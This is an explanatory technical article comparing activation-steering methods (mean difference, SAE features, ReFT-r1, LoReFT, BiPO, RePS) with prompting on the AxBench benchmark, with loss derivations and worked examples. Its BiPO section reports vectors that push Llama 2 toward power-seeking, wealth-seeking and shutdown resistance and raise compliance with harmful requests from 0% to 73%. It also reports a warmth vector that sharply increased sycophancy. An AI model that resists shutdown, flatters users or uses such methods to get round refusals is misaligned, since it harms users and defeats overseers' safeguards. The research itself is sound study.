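# Trained steering methods and prompting: how far preference objectives and hypernetworks close the gap

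## Steering, prompting and the benchmark that compares them

Steering a language model means getting it to write in a chosen way without building a new model. The usual method is to put an instruction in the prompt. For example, a sentence above the user's question can tell the model to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, and a capable model will mostly comply. The alternative leaves the prompt alone and changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers call this activation steering or representation steering.

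There are decent reasons to want activation steering as an alternative to prompting. Text from a user or a web page can override an instruction in the prompt, as *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) points out, and some behaviours are hard to get from a prompt at all. Interpretability researchers can also intervene on a specific part of the network to test their ideas about what it does. Saving computation is a weaker reason. According to *On representation steering* (2025), a Stanford blog post by Zhengxuan Wu, a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the whole context runs to a few thousand tokens. The case for activation steering therefore depends heavily on how well it steers, and in the first large comparison, which appeared in January 2025, it did much worse than prompting.

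### The residual stream and the steering vector

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In a model with two billion parameters, the list has roughly two thousand entries. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, never backwards, so a change at one token can affect everything after it.

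A steering vector v is a list of numbers of the same length as the residual stream. The experimenter chooses a layer, and whenever the model computes the stream h at that layer, the experimenter's code replaces it with

h + αv

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the direction, given by v, from the steering factor α, which scales the push in that direction. At α = 0 the model runs normally. A negative α pushes away from the concept, which is how researchers try to suppress a topic. All later layers compute from the altered stream, so a single addition halfway up the network can change the whole answer. Most work adds the vector at every token of the prompt and answer (full-sequence steering).

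It is hard to choose α. If it is too small, the answer leaves out the concept, and if it is too large, the model stops answering the question or its text becomes incoherent. The workable range also differs between vectors. The usual remedy is to search over many factors for each vector, which Bao and colleagues say takes a lot of compute because each search requires hundreds of sampled responses.

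### Where the vector comes from

The simplest recipe is the mean difference. Run the model on text that contains the concept and on text that does not, average the residual stream over each set, and subtract:

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

The recipe uses no gradient training. It assumes that the direction separating the two sets of text also makes the model produce the concept, but AxBench's results give reason to doubt this.

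A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to reconstruct the residual stream from a small number of active parts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder computes z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) from the activation x, where σ sets entries below a learned threshold to zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction zW_dec + b_dec. z has far more entries than x, and the training loss adds a penalty for each nonzero entry of z to the reconstruction error. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream that can serve as v. Training does not specify which concepts to find, so another language model typically gives each feature a short label afterwards, based on passages where it is active. One training run yields tens of thousands of features, but someone still has to find the one for the wanted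 concept, and it may not exist.

The third recipe trains v on what the model writes. It needs instructions x paired with sample responses y that contain the concept. With the model's own weights frozen, the training code inserts αv at the chosen layer, computes the probability the steered model gives to each token of the sample response, and adjusts v by gradient descent to reduce

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, with h replaced by h + αv)

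This is the language-modelling objective, which is to make the sample response more probable. The procedure takes more computation than taking an average, but it optimises something much closer to the goal.

The Stanford team behind AxBench introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning) along with the benchmark. "Rank-1" means that it learns a single direction, which the team wanted to use both to detect a concept in text and to steer towards it. During training, ReFT-r1 applies the vector only where the activations already express the concept. At test time it adds αv with the same strength everywhere, like any other steering vector. The selective training seems to matter little for steering. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a plain vector with the language-modelling objective but without this selectivity. It scored 0.633 on the larger of AxBench's two models, compared with 0.630 for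 ReFT-r1, and 0.504 on the smaller, compared with 0.509. It is therefore reasonable to treat ReFT-r1's score as that of a vector trained with a language-modelling loss using the methods of January 2025.

Two further methods give up the single vector for something slightly larger. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, write both with a steering factor, which makes them easy to compare with h + αv. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the weights. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA computes

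xW + α·xABᵀ

with A and B two trainable matrices of only r columns each. The number r is the rank. Because the second term has the same form as the first, an engineer can merge it into W and run the model at no extra cost, as long as the model has to serve only one concept.

LoReFT (low-rank representation finetuning) changes the activations instead:

h + α(hA + b − hB)Bᵀ

hB gives the coordinates of the stream along r learned directions, and hA + b gives the target values learned in training. At α = 1, LoReFT replaces the old coordinates with these values and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The edit therefore depends on h, whereas a steering vector adds the same thing to every text. LoReFT edits only prompt tokens. Wu and colleagues use rank 4 for both methods and, following AxBench, apply them at four layers. These interventions are still small, though much larger than one vector at one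 layer.

### How AxBench works

Before 2025, papers on these methods mostly tested on their own tasks, so nobody could rank the methods. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford released *AxBench* in January 2025 to allow direct comparison, and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. It covers layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned Google models with two and nine billion parameters.

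The benchmark's concepts are machine-written labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. It uses 500 labels for each of the four layers, taken from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees". Because every concept is the label of an SAE feature, the SAE method never has to search for the right feature. If anything, this should favour SAEs.

Each concept has 144 training examples. Half pair an instruction with a response that contains the concept, and the other half pair a different instruction with an ordinary response. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contain the concept, so a method that trains on them learns to push Gemma towards GPT-4o-mini's style of prose.

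Testing uses fresh instructions. For each concept the evaluation code draws ten at random from AlpacaEval, a public set of requests for testing assistants, and has the steered model answer each of them at every factor on a fixed list. A judge model from the GPT-4o family then gives every answer three ratings, each of them 0, 1 or 2:

- concept: whether the answer brings in the concept naturally
- instruction following: whether it answers the request
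- fluency: whether it reads as correct English

The steering score of an answer is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and an answer with a zero anywhere scores 0. Take an answer that follows the instruction perfectly (2), mentions the concept a bit clumsily (1) and reads well (2). Its score is 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. An answer with ratings of 2, 0 and 2 gets 0, where an ordinary average would have given it 1.33. This is the purpose of the harmonic mean: a model that writes beautifully about apple trees and ignores the question earns nothing, and neither does one that answers the question and never mentions an apple. Only five scores are possible for a single answer, namely 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

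To choose the steering factor, the code splits the ten instructions into two sets of five. It finds the factor with the best average score on one set and reports the score at that factor on the other. Each concept gets its own factor, tuned on a handful of answers and then tested on different ones. The method's final figure is the average over all 500 concepts. (A model judge makes mistakes, and Jørgensen and Hansen show answers that plainly contain the topic and still got a concept rating of 0.)

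Prompting is tested the same way, but without a steering factor. GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction for Gemma based on the concept, sometimes with examples, and this text goes before the AlpacaEval request. For baseball, the instruction might include the words "must always incorporate the concept of baseball into your responses". Nobody refines the prompts for individual concepts, so the prompting score is probably somewhat lower than a careful person could reach.

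### The gap in January 2025

The table gives steering scores from the original comparison, on the scale from 0 to 2. The linear probe in the last row is a classifier trained to detect the concept in the activations; its weights serve as the steering vector.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
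| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the setting that most later papers report, prompting scored 1.075, ReFT-r1 0.630, the mean difference 0.322 and SAE features 0.191. An answer with no zero on any criterion scores at least 1 overall, so ReFT-r1's average of 0.630 means that at least 37% of its answers got a zero on one or more criteria. The same arithmetic gives at least 68% for the mean difference and at least 81% for SAE features.

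Prompting gets only about half of the maximum score because its concept and fluency ratings are low. Heyman and Vandeputte reran the prompts on Gemma-2-9B and found average ratings of 1.055 for concept, 1.858 for relevance to the request and 1.132 for fluency. On Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.719, 1.760 and 1.072. So a prompted model nearly always answers the request but often leaves the concept out, and the smaller model does so more often. Fluency was close to 1 for every steering and prompting method they tried. An answer rated 2 for concept and relevance but 1 for fluency scores 1.5, so 1.5 is a more realistic ceiling for these models than 2.

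Their plain trained vector on the 9B model had ratings of 0.821, 1.338 and 1.023. It trails prompting on the concept, but it trails by much more on relevance, about half a point. So the vector's biggest problem at this size is that it makes the answer less relevant, at least at the strength needed to get the concept in. On the 2B model the relevance loss is much smaller (1.630 against 1.760 for prompting).

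The results differ by model size. On the 2B model, LoReFT had already roughly matched prompting in January 2025, scoring slightly higher at layer 10 and slightly lower at layer 20. Conventional finetuning also came close at layer 20, with 0.714, and LoRA reached 0.641. Only the single-vector methods were far behind. On the 9B model, no method came close to prompting. At layer 20, prompting scored 0.34 higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, and LoReFT scored about 0.06 higher, while LoRA fell slightly to 0.602. This is probably because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting directly but hardly helps interventions. If so, matching prompting on a small model is fairly weak evidence that a method will match it on a larger one.

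The choice of layer also matters for methods that act at a particular layer. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 drops from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31. Prompting does not act at a chosen layer, and its two scores for that model differ slightly only because the two layers come with different lists of concepts.

AxBench also tests concept detection, which is whether a method can tell from the activations that a text contains the concept. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* reports the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 9B model at layer 20, ReFT-r1 scores 0.966, the mean difference 0.955 and the linear probe 0.933. The probe is nearly as good at detecting concepts as the best method listed, yet it is close to useless as a steering vector, with a score of 0.108. A direction that is excellent for detecting a concept in the residual stream can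 therefore be poor for adding it. This seems to be the best single argument for training vectors on the model's output, as ReFT-r1 does, instead of deriving them from its activations.

The SAE score of 0.191 understates what SAE features can do. A label describes the text on which a feature is active, but a feature with a fitting label may still have little effect on what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues filtered out features with weak effects on the output, the score on the same 9B layer rose to 0.546, according to Stanford NLP. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature to the tags that users had given the posts on which it was active. They then kept the 50 best pairs per site and chose a steering factor for each pair separately. For several sites, the resulting features steered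 about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but still trailed prompting. The comparison is loose because the experiment used layers 17 and 32 and simpler concepts, and the simpler concepts also raised the prompting score. Still, the results suggest that much of the original SAE result came from bad labels and poor feature selection.

### The share of the gap closed

A score of, say, 0.850 on Gemma-2-9B is hard to interpret alone. The natural question is how far it gets from some earlier method towards prompting:

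share of the gap closed = (method score − baseline score) / (prompting score − baseline score)

A value of 0 means the method does no better than the baseline, 1 means it matches prompting, and anything above 1 means it outperforms prompting. For ReFT-r1, with the mean difference as baseline, the share is (0.630 − 0.322) / (1.075 − 0.322), or 0.41. Training with a language-modelling loss had therefore closed about 41% of the gap between an untrained vector and a prompt before any of the newer methods appeared.

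How much of the gap to prompting a method closes depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a new method scores 0.850 at layer 20 of the 9B model. It has closed 75% of the gap measured from SAE features, 70% from the mean difference, 49% from ReFT-r1, and only 24% from LoReFT, the strongest trained baseline in the table. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) instead reports its gains relative to the unsteered model. On AxBench that model would score near 0, because an ordinary answer seldom mentions the concept, so the same method would appear to have closed almost 80% of the gap. All of these percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing with the mean difference shows how much training improves on no training, while comparing with ReFT-r1 shows how much a newer training method improves on the earlier one.

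The ratio also becomes useless when the baseline is close to prompting. On the 2B model at layer 20, LoReFT is only 0.009 behind prompting, so a new method that beat LoReFT by 0.01 would close more than 100% of the gap. Differences of that size are well within the noise. When Heyman and Vandeputte reran prompting on AxBench, they got 0.720 on the 2B model and 1.054 on the 9B, compared with the original 0.731 and 1.075.

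## The first vectors trained on preference pairs, 2024 to early 2025

ReFT-r1 learns from sample responses that contain the concept. The year before AxBench appeared, Cao, Zhang and colleagues trained steering vectors on preference pairs instead (*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, 2024). Each pair is one question with two responses, and training makes one response more likely and the other less likely. They called the method bidirectional preference optimization (BiPO) and aimed it at behaviours such as seeking power or making up facts, rather than topics like apple trees.

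### Why a mean difference can miss the behaviour

Cao and colleagues started from a fault they saw in contrastive activation addition (CAA), a popular mean-difference method. CAA makes two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. It takes the difference between the two copies' activations at that last letter and averages it over hundreds of questions. Because the copies differ by a single token, the subtraction cancels out nearly everything else about the text.

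The text a model writes after an answer letter may not match that answer. In one question, the choice is between keeping a buried gold deposit secret (answer A) and telling the authorities. Cao and colleagues put the letter A after the question, added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and let Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat continue the text. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth, then discussed integrity. So the activation at the letter A reflects the presence of an A in the text, not a state that leads the model to write a greedy answer. This is only one example, but for harmful requests they found the same mismatch in nearly every training example.

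This objection applies less directly to AxBench's mean difference, which doesn't depend on answer letters. But Cao and colleagues also compared BiPO with a mean-difference method that used free-form text, and that method steered poorly too.

### From DPO to the BiPO loss

BiPO borrows its loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for finetuning a whole model on human preferences. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on people's choices between answers. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. Under that penalty, the best possible model has a known form. It multiplies the original model's probability for each answer y by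 exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + (a term that depends only on x)

where p_ref is the original model, usually called the reference model. A standard model of choice says that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term that depends only on x cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs nothing except the probabilities from two language models:

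−log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

Cao and colleagues freeze the model and train only the vector v. The steered model takes the place of p, and the same model without the vector takes the place of p_ref. For a question q with a target response r_T and an opposite response r_O, the BiPO loss is

−log σ( dβ log [p(r_T | q, h + dv) / p(r_T | q)] − dβ log [p(r_O | q, h + dv) / p(r_O | q)] )

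The first logarithm measures how much steering raises the probability of the target response compared with the unsteered model, and the second does the same for the opposite response. β is 0.1. The new variable is d, which the training code sets to +1 or −1 at random at each step. When d is −1, the code subtracts the vector instead of adding it, and the minus sign in front of both logarithms makes the opposite response the preferred one. The same vector therefore has to produce the behaviour when added and the opposite behaviour when subtracted.

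### One training step

Suppose the model is asked whether it would like to be president. The target response is an eager yes, and the opposite response is a polite refusal. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for the two responses, summed over their tokens, at some point during training.

| Response | Unsteered | With v added | With v subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (eager yes) | −120 | −112 | −125 |
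| Opposite (refusal) | −80 | −84 | −79 |

If the code draws d = +1, it compares the first two columns. Steering raised the target by 8 and lowered the opposite by 4, a difference of 12. Multiplying by β gives 1.2, and the loss is −log σ(1.2) = 0.26. If the code draws d = −1, it uses the last column. The target fell by 5 and the opposite rose by 1, a difference of −6. Multiplying by dβ = −0.1 gives 0.6, and the loss is 0.44. Either way, the optimiser changes v slightly to reduce the loss. Training starts from v = 0, where steering has no effect and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair.

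The unsteered log-probabilities do not depend on v, so for a given pair they affect only the size of the update, not its direction. The size is proportional to 1 − σ, which is 0.50 at the start of training, 0.23 in the d = +1 case and 0.35 in the d = −1 case. DPO has the same weighting, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. In steering, however, the weighting can shrink the update while the target is still the less probable response. In the example, the model with v added still assigns the refusal a much higher log-probability than the eager yes (−84 against −112), yet the update is already less than half its initial size. This happens because the loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one and does not require the steered model to make the target the more probable response.

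### The original results

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues trained one vector per behaviour at a single middle layer, using roughly 300 to 700 examples for each, and applied it at every token. Four of the behaviours came from Anthropic's persona tests: seeking power, seeking wealth, resisting shutdown, and accepting a change of goals that would make the model less helpful, honest and harmless. GPT-4 rated the model's open-ended answers from 1 to 4. For power-seeking, 1 meant a clear refusal and 2 a neutral answer.

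On a four-point scale, Llama 2's average power-seeking score was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Doubling the vector's strength widened the range to 1.08 to 2.88. Wealth-seeking rose from 1.46 to 1.89, and to 2.59 at double strength, while willingness to accept a harmful change of goals rose only from 1.50 to 1.62. These shifts are moderate, but the range was wider than with either mean-difference method.

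The effect on harmful requests was much larger. Unsteered Llama 2 complied with none of them, and neither mean-difference vector changed that, but adding the BiPO vector raised compliance to 73%. Subtracting the vector cut the success rate of nonsense suffixes, which an algorithm had optimised to defeat the model's refusals, from 16% to zero.

To check for side effects, Cao and colleagues ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 30 questions from each of its 57 subjects. Llama 2 scored 45.9% unsteered and between 45.4% and 46.0% with the four persona vectors. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the test didn't require the model to write anything long and used the vectors only at single strength, whereas some of the most striking steered answers came from double strength.

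The vectors also worked without retraining on Vicuna-7B and a Chinese-language model, both finetuned from Llama 2. The Chinese-language model was tested with questions in Chinese. These results are evidence that a vector can still work after the model is finetuned, but not that it transfers between unrelated models.

Adding a second vector raised the score for the first vector's behaviour, a less expected result. Adding the wealth vector to the power-seeking vector raised the power-seeking score from 2.38 to 2.67. Adding the vector for accepting harmful goal changes to the one for making up facts raised the made-up-facts score from 2.64 to 3.24. Cao and colleagues describe this as synergy, but the vectors may overlap. A typical question in the made-up-facts test is whether NATO is a rock band, and the goal-change questions are requests for the model's consent, so a general push towards saying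 yes would raise both scores.

Prompting played only a small part in these experiments. For wealth-seeking, Cao and colleagues put five or ten examples of the behaviour in Llama 2's prompt, which scored 1.68 and 1.63, well below the vector's 2.59. Combining five examples with the vector at double strength scored 3.40. Examples are only one form of prompting, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may not learn much from them.

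### The Gemini trial

Alex Turner, Mark Kurzeja and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared BiPO with stronger baselines on Gemini 1.5, then a production model, and published the results in 2025. They wanted to make Gemini more factual, so they trained vectors to favour correct answers over incorrect ones on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. The prompting baseline put the same 256 questions and their answers in the prompt. A second baseline was a LoRA trained on the same data.

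Google updated the model partway through the project. The table shows the gains on TruthfulQA over the unmodified model, which scored about 75% both before and after the update.

| Method | Gain on first version (points) | Gain on second version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BiPO vector | 16 | 17.6 |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 4 | 20 |
| LoRA | 17.8 | at least 20 |

BiPO did about as well on the second version as on the first. It lost its lead because prompting improved so much, which the team attributes to the updated Gemini being better at following instructions and learning from examples. AxBench's two Gemma models show a similar pattern. On the second version, BiPO still closed 88% of the gap between the unsteered model and prompting, and a difference of 2.4 points on a few hundred questions is too small to say with confidence which is better. But a method that requires access to the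 model's internals has to clearly outperform prompting to justify that requirement.

Other results also got worse. On the first version, a judge had preferred the steered model's free-form answers 56.6% of the time. On the second, the vectors made free-form answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. An apparent gain on a separate hallucination test turned out to come from reversed labels. An internal customer had strongly preferred steering to a system prompt on the first version, but strongly preferred the system prompt on the second.

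The team ended the project. Turner and Kurzeja call the result "largely negative", and Turner credits Ryan Greenblatt, a fellow researcher, with having been more sceptical from the start. They are cautious about what the result means for BiPO, because they found TruthfulQA to be a low-quality dataset and the vectors may have picked up superficial patterns in the answer options rather than anything to do with truth. They remained interested in vectors that switch on only under certain conditions. The random sign, which trains the vector in both directions, didn't seem to matter on Gemini. Plain DPO worked about as well, and they recommend it because it is simpler. Cao and colleagues had found a small benefit on Llama 2, where training in both directions raised the top power-seeking score from 2.66 to 2.88.

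### A vector as a dose

BiPO did prove useful in a study where prompting was a poor substitute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) examined how people react to AI that tries to build a relationship with them. Their randomised trials involved 3,534 people, 2,028 of whom signed up to talk to the model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers needed a model whose warmth they could set to several evenly spaced levels, and that would stay at its assigned level whatever participants said.

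Three language models wrote the training conversations. Each conversation had a warm, personal reply and a formal, distant one, giving 15,896 preference pairs, more than twenty times as many as Cao and colleagues had for any persona. Kirk and colleagues kept the BiPO loss and β = 0.1 and trained 32 vectors on Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, varying the layer and the length of training. They chose a vector for layer 31 of the 70B model because it gave a steep change in warmth with little loss of coherence.

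They compared the vector with prompts that asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for matching levels of warmth. An automated judge scored warmth from 1 to 10. Changing the steering factor by one unit changed the score by 2.39 points, compared with 1.83 for the equivalent change in Claude's prompt and 0.78 for GPT-4o's. The vector gave a wider range of control, but the comparison is between different models and depends on which prompt is treated as equivalent to which factor. It also doesn't measure how good the answers are at the best setting.

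The test of resistance is more convincing. Midway through a conversation, simulated users asked the model to change its style, for instance to act more like a tool. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points, while the prompted models' scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5. Unsteered Llama also changed its style, so the stability came from the vector. This test used steering factors of ±1.5, somewhat stronger than the ±1 limit in the trials.

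Within that limit, scores on most of 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. But sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a factor of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so the warmth vector also increased flattery to a large extent. Participants in the trials became most attached to the model at a factor of 0.5 and less so at 1. An experiment that compared only a cold model with a very warm one, without the intermediate strengths that steering allows, would have missed this.

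### Shifting a trait and inserting a concept

BiPO trains −v to produce the losing response. This makes sense for traits such as warmth or power-seeking, which have opposites, because the losing response is then a cold reply or a refusal. A concept like apple trees has no opposite, and the losing response on AxBench is just an ordinary answer. There is no obvious reason why the direction towards ordinary answers should be the reverse of the direction away from them. Traits also interfere less with answering the question. A model can warmly explain how to boil an egg without leaving anything out, but it has to digress to mention apple trees.

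Results from other groups suggest that how well steering works depends on the type of behaviour, though they differ on which types are easy. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with mean-difference vectors and compared the results with prompting. On a 0 to 100 scale, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far lower on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that steering can bring out dispositions but is less able to supply knowledge. These scores measure only the trait. The average relevance of answers was 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompting, so even the personality scores make steering look better than it was.

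Steering difficulty does not divide neatly between deep traits and surface features. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 concepts on three small models and counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and included the concept. With mean-difference vectors on Gemma-2-2B, the success rate across all strengths was 12% for formatting features such as emojis, compared with 27% for personas and topics. But *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) lists bullet points and all-caps emphasis among the ten easiest traits on both of its models, with rhyme and screenplay format among the ten hardest. Difficulty may depend more on whether the model can make the change a few words at a time or has to plan the whole answer around it.

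Most of this evidence comes from untrained vectors, and training can change the results even for traits. On Llama-3.1-8B, Heyman and Vandeputte got trait scores of about 88 with trained vectors and 50 with mean-difference vectors at the same level of coherence. But on Qwen2.5-7B, mean-difference vectors scored slightly higher.

For BiPO, Wu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is the problem. In their example, the target answer to a programming question keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. The unsteered model gives such an answer extremely low probability, and a loss tied to that model discourages drastic changes. This could happen with the numbers from the training step. Suppose the unsteered model prefers the ordinary answer by 100 in log-probability. Once steering has closed 40 of that gap, the term inside σ is 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the size of the update has fallen from 0.50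 to 0.02, so training has almost stopped with 60 still to close. If the initial gap were only 20, the same loss would have carried the model well past the point where it prefers the target.

This is a hypothesis, and the jailbreak result is some evidence against it, since a rise in compliance from 0% to 73% is a large change. But refusal may depend mostly on the first few words. Once the model has begun to comply, the rest of the answer is fairly probable anyway, whereas each new mention of the bridge is improbable. A smaller β would also keep the updates large for longer, and a larger steering factor at test time could make up for some of the missing strength. Still, BiPO did worse than a loss without a reference model when Wu and colleagues ran both on AxBench.

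## How reference-free preference steering (RePS) trains a vector

Wu and colleagues published reference-free preference steering (RePS), the loss without a reference model, in May 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year. RePS drops BiPO's tie to the unsteered model, which they suspect limits drastic changes. BiPO inherited this tie from DPO, which permanently changes a model's weights, so staying near the original protects the model's other abilities. The tie makes less sense for a steering vector, which leaves the weights unchanged and can be switched off.

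### A reward without a reference model

RePS builds on simple preference optimization (SimPO), a method for finetuning whole models. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's reward with the average log-probability of a response's tokens:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log p(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and p is the model in training. With y_w the preferred response and y_l the other one, the loss is

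−log σ( (β / |y_w|) log p(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log p(y_l | x) − γ )

The number γ is a target margin that trains for a clear lead of the preferred response, not just a narrow one.

RePS divides each response's log-probability by its length because it has no reference model. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, and each term is zero or negative, so long responses usually have lower totals than short ones. In DPO, the reference model's total also falls with length, so subtracting it cancels most of the effect. Without a reference model, a loss based on totals would favour the shorter response.

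Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refa* that models can lower a length-normalised loss by cutting poor responses short, without learning what was wrong with them. It is unclear whether this matters for steering vectors. Wu and colleagues found that steering scores rose when they left the end-of-text token out of training, but they suspect this is because the judge model gives higher scores to longer answers.

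### The positive and negative terms

Each training example for RePS has an instruction x, a response y_c that contains the concept, and an ordinary response y to the same instruction. The positive term compares the two responses while the training code adds the vector:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, h + αv) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, h + αv)

There is no γ. SimPO multiplies both responses by the same fixed β, but RePS multiplies only the preferred one, by a weight that differs from pair to pair:

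β⁺ = max( log p(y | x) − log p(y_c | x), 1 )

These log-probabilities come from the unsteered model, so RePS is not strictly "reference-free". The less probable the concept response is under that model, the more weight it gets, which is the opposite of the original model's effect in BiPO. β⁺ does not depend on v, so the training code could compute it once per pair and store it.

The negative term covers the case where the concept should be absent. BiPO handles this by subtracting the vector, which assumes that the concept has an opposite. RePS removes from the stream whatever it already contains in the direction of v:

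h − [max(h·v, 0) / ‖v‖²] v

The dot product h·v is large when the stream points the same way as v, and dividing by the squared length ‖v‖² gives the multiple of v to take out. If the stream already points away from v, the maximum is zero and h stays as it is. Writing h₀ for the result, the negative term is

Δ⁻ = (β⁻ / |y|) log p(y | x, h₀) − (1 / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, h₀)

Now the ordinary response is the preferred one. β⁻ is defined like β⁺ with the two responses swapped, and it nearly always equals 1, because the unsteered model seldom finds the concept response more probable. The full loss for a pair is

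−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

RePS suits topics better than BiPO's symmetric training does, because the model only has to answer normally once the direction is removed, and the effect of adding −v doesn't matter. However, Wu and colleagues' test of whether a vector can suppress a concept is inconsistent with this training, because it adds the vector with a negative factor, which the training never does.

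The negative term also pushes v towards the direction the model uses to represent the concept. During training, the model reads the concept response token by token, so its residual stream comes to represent the concept, such as gambling. If v matches the direction for gambling, removing that direction from the stream makes further talk of gambling less probable, which lowers the loss. The strength of this effect depends on the negative term's weight relative to the positive term.

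### A training pair

AxBench's original data could not supply such pairs because its responses with and without the concept answer different instructions. Wu and colleagues kept the 72 instructions per concept that had a concept response and used the model to be steered to generate an ordinary response to each. The example command in *AxBench*'s released code specifies Gemma-2-2B for this. The concept responses still come from GPT-4o-mini, so the two responses in a pair differ in source as well as topic.

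One instruction in the development set asks for some of the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, a series of fantasy novels, and the concept is online gambling and casinos. The preferred response is a florid paragraph that compares one noble house to a slot machine and another to chips on a roulette table. The other response is a bare list of ten houses. The preferred response answers the question less well, since it names only four houses, three of which are among the great houses of the novels. A vector trained on such targets learns to bring in casinos but makes responses somewhat less relevant, and relevance is where steering on the 9B model scored furthest below prompting.

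The next table gives made-up log-probabilities for this pair at some point in training.

| Response | Tokens | Unsteered, total | Unsteered, per token | With αv added, per token | With v removed, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino paragraph | 120 | −300 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Plain list | 100 | −80 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.85 |

The weight β⁺ is −80 − (−300) = 220, and β⁻ is 1. The positive term is

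Δ⁺ = 220 × (−2.0) + 1.5 = −438.5

and its loss, −log σ(−438.5), is 438.5. The negative term is −0.85 + 2.6 = 1.75, with a loss of 0.16. So almost the whole loss comes from one thing, the low probability of the casino paragraph under steering.

### A preference loss that behaves like language modelling

This lopsided result follows from the formula. When Δ is far below zero, −log σ(Δ) is almost exactly −Δ, so the positive loss becomes

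β⁺ × (average negative log-probability of y_c) − (average negative log-probability of y)

The left part is a weighted language-modelling objective. In the example, its weight of 220 divided by 120 tokens is about 1.8, so the left part equals the usual sum over tokens multiplied by 1.8. Pairs count for more when the unsteered model assigns their concept response a lower probability per token. The right part lowers the probability of the ordinary response, but its weight is 1, compared with 220 for the left part.

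The logistic function σ, which distinguishes a preference loss from plain language modelling, has hardly any effect here. It shrinks the update as the model comes to favour the preferred response, but the update falls to half only when Δ⁺ reaches zero. With the plain list at −1.5 per token, the casino paragraph would have to reach −0.007, which means the steered model would have to give each of its tokens a probability of about 99%. Probabilities that high are unattainable for prose that could have gone many ways. On these numbers, RePS's updates therefore never fade, whereas BiPO's can fade too early, as the earlier example of a gap of 100 showed.

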